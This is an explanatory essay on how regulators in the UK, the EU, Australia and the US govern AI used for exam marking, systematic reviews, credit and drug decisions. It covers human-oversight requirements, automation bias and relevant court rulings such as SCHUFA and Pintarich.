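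In November 2026 the guidance caused a public dispute. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a London school, objected that teachers had no training in marking with AI and could use any chatbot they liked, according to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*. He also said there was no evidence that general chatbots could mark fairly or accurately. That claim is too strong for short GCSE answers, where Fox and colleagues found close agreement with examiners. It is more justified for long coursework, since Corsi and colleagues found much weaker agreement on university assignments. JCQ replied that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking, which is a broader ban than the "sole marker" wording of its 2025 guidance.

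Some in the industry would like Ofqual to move faster. When Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026, it said its regulatory approach had not changed, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. The e-Assessment Association's response, *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, cited a project in which an AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time and referred answers to people when its confidence was low. The association's members include technology providers, so it has an interest in the matter. However well this arrangement worked, it would break Ofqual's rule if no person marked the answers the AI was confident about.

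### Systematic reviews: justify the use and report it

The main organisations that publish systematic reviews have not banned AI from any step. In November 2025 Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence issued a joint statement. According to Cochrane's summary, *Setting the standards for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, authors remain responsible for their review, must ensure that AI does not compromise its rigour or integrity, and must report how they used it. The statement calls for human oversight and asks authors to justify using AI. It also supports a set of recommendations called RAISE and asks AI developers to document their tools' limitations and possible biases.

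It makes some sense for the rule to be more permissive for literature reviews than for exam marking. If a review's authors report their methods properly, other researchers can repeat the search and look up the excluded studies, whereas a student cannot inspect how thousands of other scripts were marked. Authors who used an AI without saying so would deprive readers of a reason to check.

Showing that AI has not weakened the review is the hard part. Suppose an AI screens 10,000 citations and rejects 9,700. The reviewers read 300 of the rejected citations at random and find no eligible study. This puts an upper bound of about 1% on the share of rejected citations that were eligible. The check would still be almost worthless, because 1% of 9,700 is 97 studies and the whole review might include only 40.

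The authors would learn more from testing the AI on studies they already know to be eligible, perhaps from an earlier edition of the review. If there are 60 such studies and the AI finds them all, the upper bound on the share it misses is about 5%, as long as the new studies are no harder to recognise than the old ones. Authors could also cite a published accuracy figure such as otto-SR's, but they would then need to argue that it holds for their topic.

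### Automated decisions about people

Data protection law applies when an evaluation uses information about an identifiable person. This includes exam scripts, because the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's written answers are personal data. A study of a drug's average effect or an audit of an AI model is not a decision about a particular person.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European regulators' guidelines give university admission as an example of a decision with significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under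 the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having the AI only advise. The Court of Justice dealt with a version of this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had received negative information from SCHUFA about an applicant, identified as OQ, and refused the loan. OQ asked SCHUFA for details of how it had processed the data. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only informed the lenders, who made the decisions.

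The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, and the bank might not be able to give one.

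The ruling concerned credit scores, but the same reasoning could apply to an outside company whose AI marks exams for a university. If the university nearly always adopts the AI's marks, the company may be making automated decisions about students, even though a staff member signs the results. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

An official can agree with nearly all of an AI's decisions without drawing strongly on it. If she upholds 995 of its 1,000 refusals, she may be following the AI, or she may be judging each case herself and finding that the AI is nearly always right. The authority could find out by planting some wrong refusals and seeing whether she upholds them.

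### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people, as long as they tell those people about the decisions and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data.

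The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

In guidance on AI written before the Act, the UK data protection regulator said that reviewers must play an active part and not routinely apply the system's recommendations. They need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it against the other information available. An authority can put competence and the power to overrule into a job description, but it needs evidence that reviewers use them, and a reviewer who has 40 seconds for each essay probably can't.

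An English exam board that met all these conditions for automated decisions would still break Ofqual's rule if it let an AI mark alone. Data protection law sets a general minimum for decisions about people, and the regulator of a particular field may demand more.

### When a machine's output is not a decision

The person affected in the SCHUFA case benefited because the court treated a machine's output as a decision, whereas the taxpayer in the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) lost out because the court did not.

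Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum in tax and interest. In December 2014 the office sent him a letter stating that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by the end of January. He paid, but the office later told him the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest. An officer had entered some details into a template, and a computer had generated the letter.

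Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court ruled that the office had never decided to waive the interest. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had not considered whether to waive anything. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision has to adapt to automation and that an authority should not be able to disown something it has issued in the form of a decision because of what an official was or wasn't thinking.

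The software was a template, not an AI, and the case was decided under one country's law. But the majority's reasoning would create a serious problem for an authority that used an AI as sole assessor. Suppose a board published a grade that no person had considered, and the student gave up a job to take the university place the grade earned her. If the board later found the grade too high, it could claim it had never decided on a grade.

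A legislature can make the authority answerable for the machine's output, though this does not make the output correct. Australia's social security law, for example, treats a decision made by an approved computer program as a decision of the department's head.

### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI according to the risk of its use. Its list of high-risk uses includes several kinds of evaluation. In education, the list covers AI used to decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or monitor tests for cheating. In public services, it covers AI used to assess eligibility for essential benefits. It also covers assessments of creditworthiness, the pricing of life and health insurance, and some assessments in policing, asylum and the courts. The list does not mention systematic reviews, drug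 applications or the auditing of AI models.

An AI system on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. One example in the Act's preamble is software that checks a teacher's past grades for deviations from their usual pattern. This is close to the quality assurance that Ofqual supports, and the reasoning is similar, since a person has already made the judgement. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people.

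Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output, in any particular case
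- stop it.

The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to confirm every output. It does require at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it when certain systems identify people by their faces or other physical features, so the lack of a general requirement appears deliberate. For an exam or a benefit claim, the people overseeing the system must be able to intervene, and the amount of oversight depends on the risk and on how independently the system acts.

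Few laws name automation bias, but awareness of it is a modest requirement, since people in some of the experiments missed errors even after a warning. A developer could meet the requirement more convincingly by testing whether overseers using its interface catch planted errors.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, so a school or benefits office does not have to comply until then. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

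### The FDA's test for AI evidence from companies

The Ofqual and data protection rules mainly concern what people do. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft seven-step framework that focuses instead on the evidence for relying on the AI. It applies when a company uses AI to produce information that supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. In one of its examples, a company wants to use an AI to identify trial participants at low risk of a drug's life-threatening side effect. These participants would not need to stay in hospital for monitoring after a dose.

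1. *Define the question.* Which participants can safely go without hospital monitoring?
2. *Define the context of use.* The company describes what the model will do, and whether other evidence will also help to answer the question.
3. *Assess the risk.* This depends on how much influence the model has compared with other evidence, and on the consequences of a wrong decision. If the AI alone decides who goes home, both are high.
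4. *Plan how to establish credibility.* The plan covers the model, the data used to develop it, and how the company will test it. A riskier use calls for more rigorous evidence.
5. *Carry out the plan.*
6. *Document the results*, including any departures from the plan.
7. *Decide whether the model is adequate for that context.* If it isn't, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously, add controls, change the model or give up the proposed use.

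The third step explains why the same model can be acceptable in one arrangement and not in another. In the FDA's other main example, an AI checks that vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug, and the manufacturer independently measures a sample of vials before releasing a batch. A mistake by the AI would matter a great deal, but the AI has less influence because the independent measurements could reveal the mistake.

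Testing for the particular use also guards against the common mistake of assuming that an AI accurate on one task will be accurate on others. A company that wanted to use a model for children could not rely on the model's success in identifying low-risk adults. Because the company sets its plan before it sees the results, it has less room to pick whichever measure makes the model look best.

FDA guidance, whether draft or final, is a recommendation, and companies can depart from it if they satisfy the law another way. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which likewise call for a clear context of use and an assessment in proportion to the risk.

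The framework covers evidence that companies submit and does not apply to the FDA's own assistant, Elsa, although the seven steps would suit it well. Suppose a reviewer asks Elsa to find every case of liver injury in a set of trials and then reads only those cases. Elsa's influence is high because the reviewer is unlikely to discover a case it left out, and missing a case could have serious consequences. The FDA could run Elsa on past applications in which reviewers had already identified cases of liver injury, and publish how many of those cases it missed.

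White House memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires US agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, continue to monitor it and keep it under human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. An agency could argue that its AI falls outside this category because it only assists reviewers. Whether that is right should depend on how much the reviewers rely on the AI, as in the SCHUFA case, and the FDA has not published figures that would settle the question.

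### A human in every case, or accountability for the whole system

Ofqual's rule requires a person's judgement for each student, but financial regulators have started to doubt that human involvement in every case is the right safeguard. In May 2026 executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than a "human in the loop" (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, went further in a speech on 30 June, saying that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do "is unlikely to be realistic" (CNA, *Agentic AI may require regulatory reform, BOE's Breeden says*). She thought more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed.

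Some of the firms they regulate had already made a similar argument. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants thought that the traditional way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, was becoming untenable for complex AI. Several wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring whole systems and setting limits on their outcomes. Firms have an interest in cheaper checks, but they may still be right about what checking can achieve.

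None of them was talking about exam marks. Breeden's examples were agents that shop for consumers or trade in financial markets, which might be useless if a person had to approve each step. An exam board, by contrast, has weeks to produce its results. Banks also work under rules that make named senior managers responsible for particular parts of the business, so there is already someone to hold accountable for a system as a whole.

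Having a person review every case has advantages that no statistic about the system can replace. The student knows that somebody read her work, and that person can be asked about it. There is also a decision-maker of the kind that the majority in *Pintarich* looked for. But if reviewers miss more than half of the subtle errors, as participants did in some of the experiments, the student gets less protection than she thinks.

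For example, an AI might mark 100,000 exam scripts and get 1,000 badly wrong. Examiners would need 5,000 hours to spend three minutes checking each mark. If they caught 40% of the errors, they would correct 400 and leave 600.

With the same 5,000 hours, the board could instead have examiners mark 30,000 scripts from scratch, at ten minutes each, without seeing the AI's marks. It would choose 3,000 at random to estimate the overall error rate, and then the 27,000 the AI was least confident about. If those 27,000 contain 60% of the errors, and examiners correct 80% of the errors in the scripts they mark, the board corrects 480, plus a few more from the random sample. It can also estimate how many errors it missed. But if the AI's confidence is unrelated to where its errors are, the 30,000 scripts will contain only about 300 errors and examiners will correct about 240, so the board would have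 done better to check every mark.

Even in the favourable case, about 70,000 students would have no human marker, so Ofqual's rule would forbid the plan even though the plan would leave fewer wrong marks. Someone who cares only about the number of errors will find the rule hard to defend. Ofqual can reply that students are entitled to a person's judgement and to an appeal against it, and that the board's assumptions about the AI's confidence may not hold for the next exam paper.

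Scholars also disagree about whether regulators hold AI to an unfair standard. Zerilli and colleagues, as discussed by Williamson, argue that human reasoning is about as opaque as a neural network's, so people who demand full transparency from AI are asking for more than they get from each other. Maclure objects that this argument compares an AI with an isolated person. A judge may be biased, but she works within an institution designed to correct for individual judges' biases. Examiners likewise work under mark schemes, standardisation and monitoring.

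Maclure uses this to argue against leniency for AI, but it also suggests that both sides of the regulatory dispute are partly right. Human marking never depended on the individual examiner alone, so adding one examiner at the end of an AI process does not make it equivalent to human marking. An authority that drops case-by-case review would need equivalent safeguards around the AI, including a way for the person affected to get a fresh human judgement.

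It would also need a way to undo what the AI had done. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or "kill switches", that would halt trading if AI models went wrong. Halting trading prevents further losses, but stopping an exam board's AI would not correct the grades already issued. If the board discovered a fault in August, it would have to find and re-mark the affected scripts while universities were filling their places.
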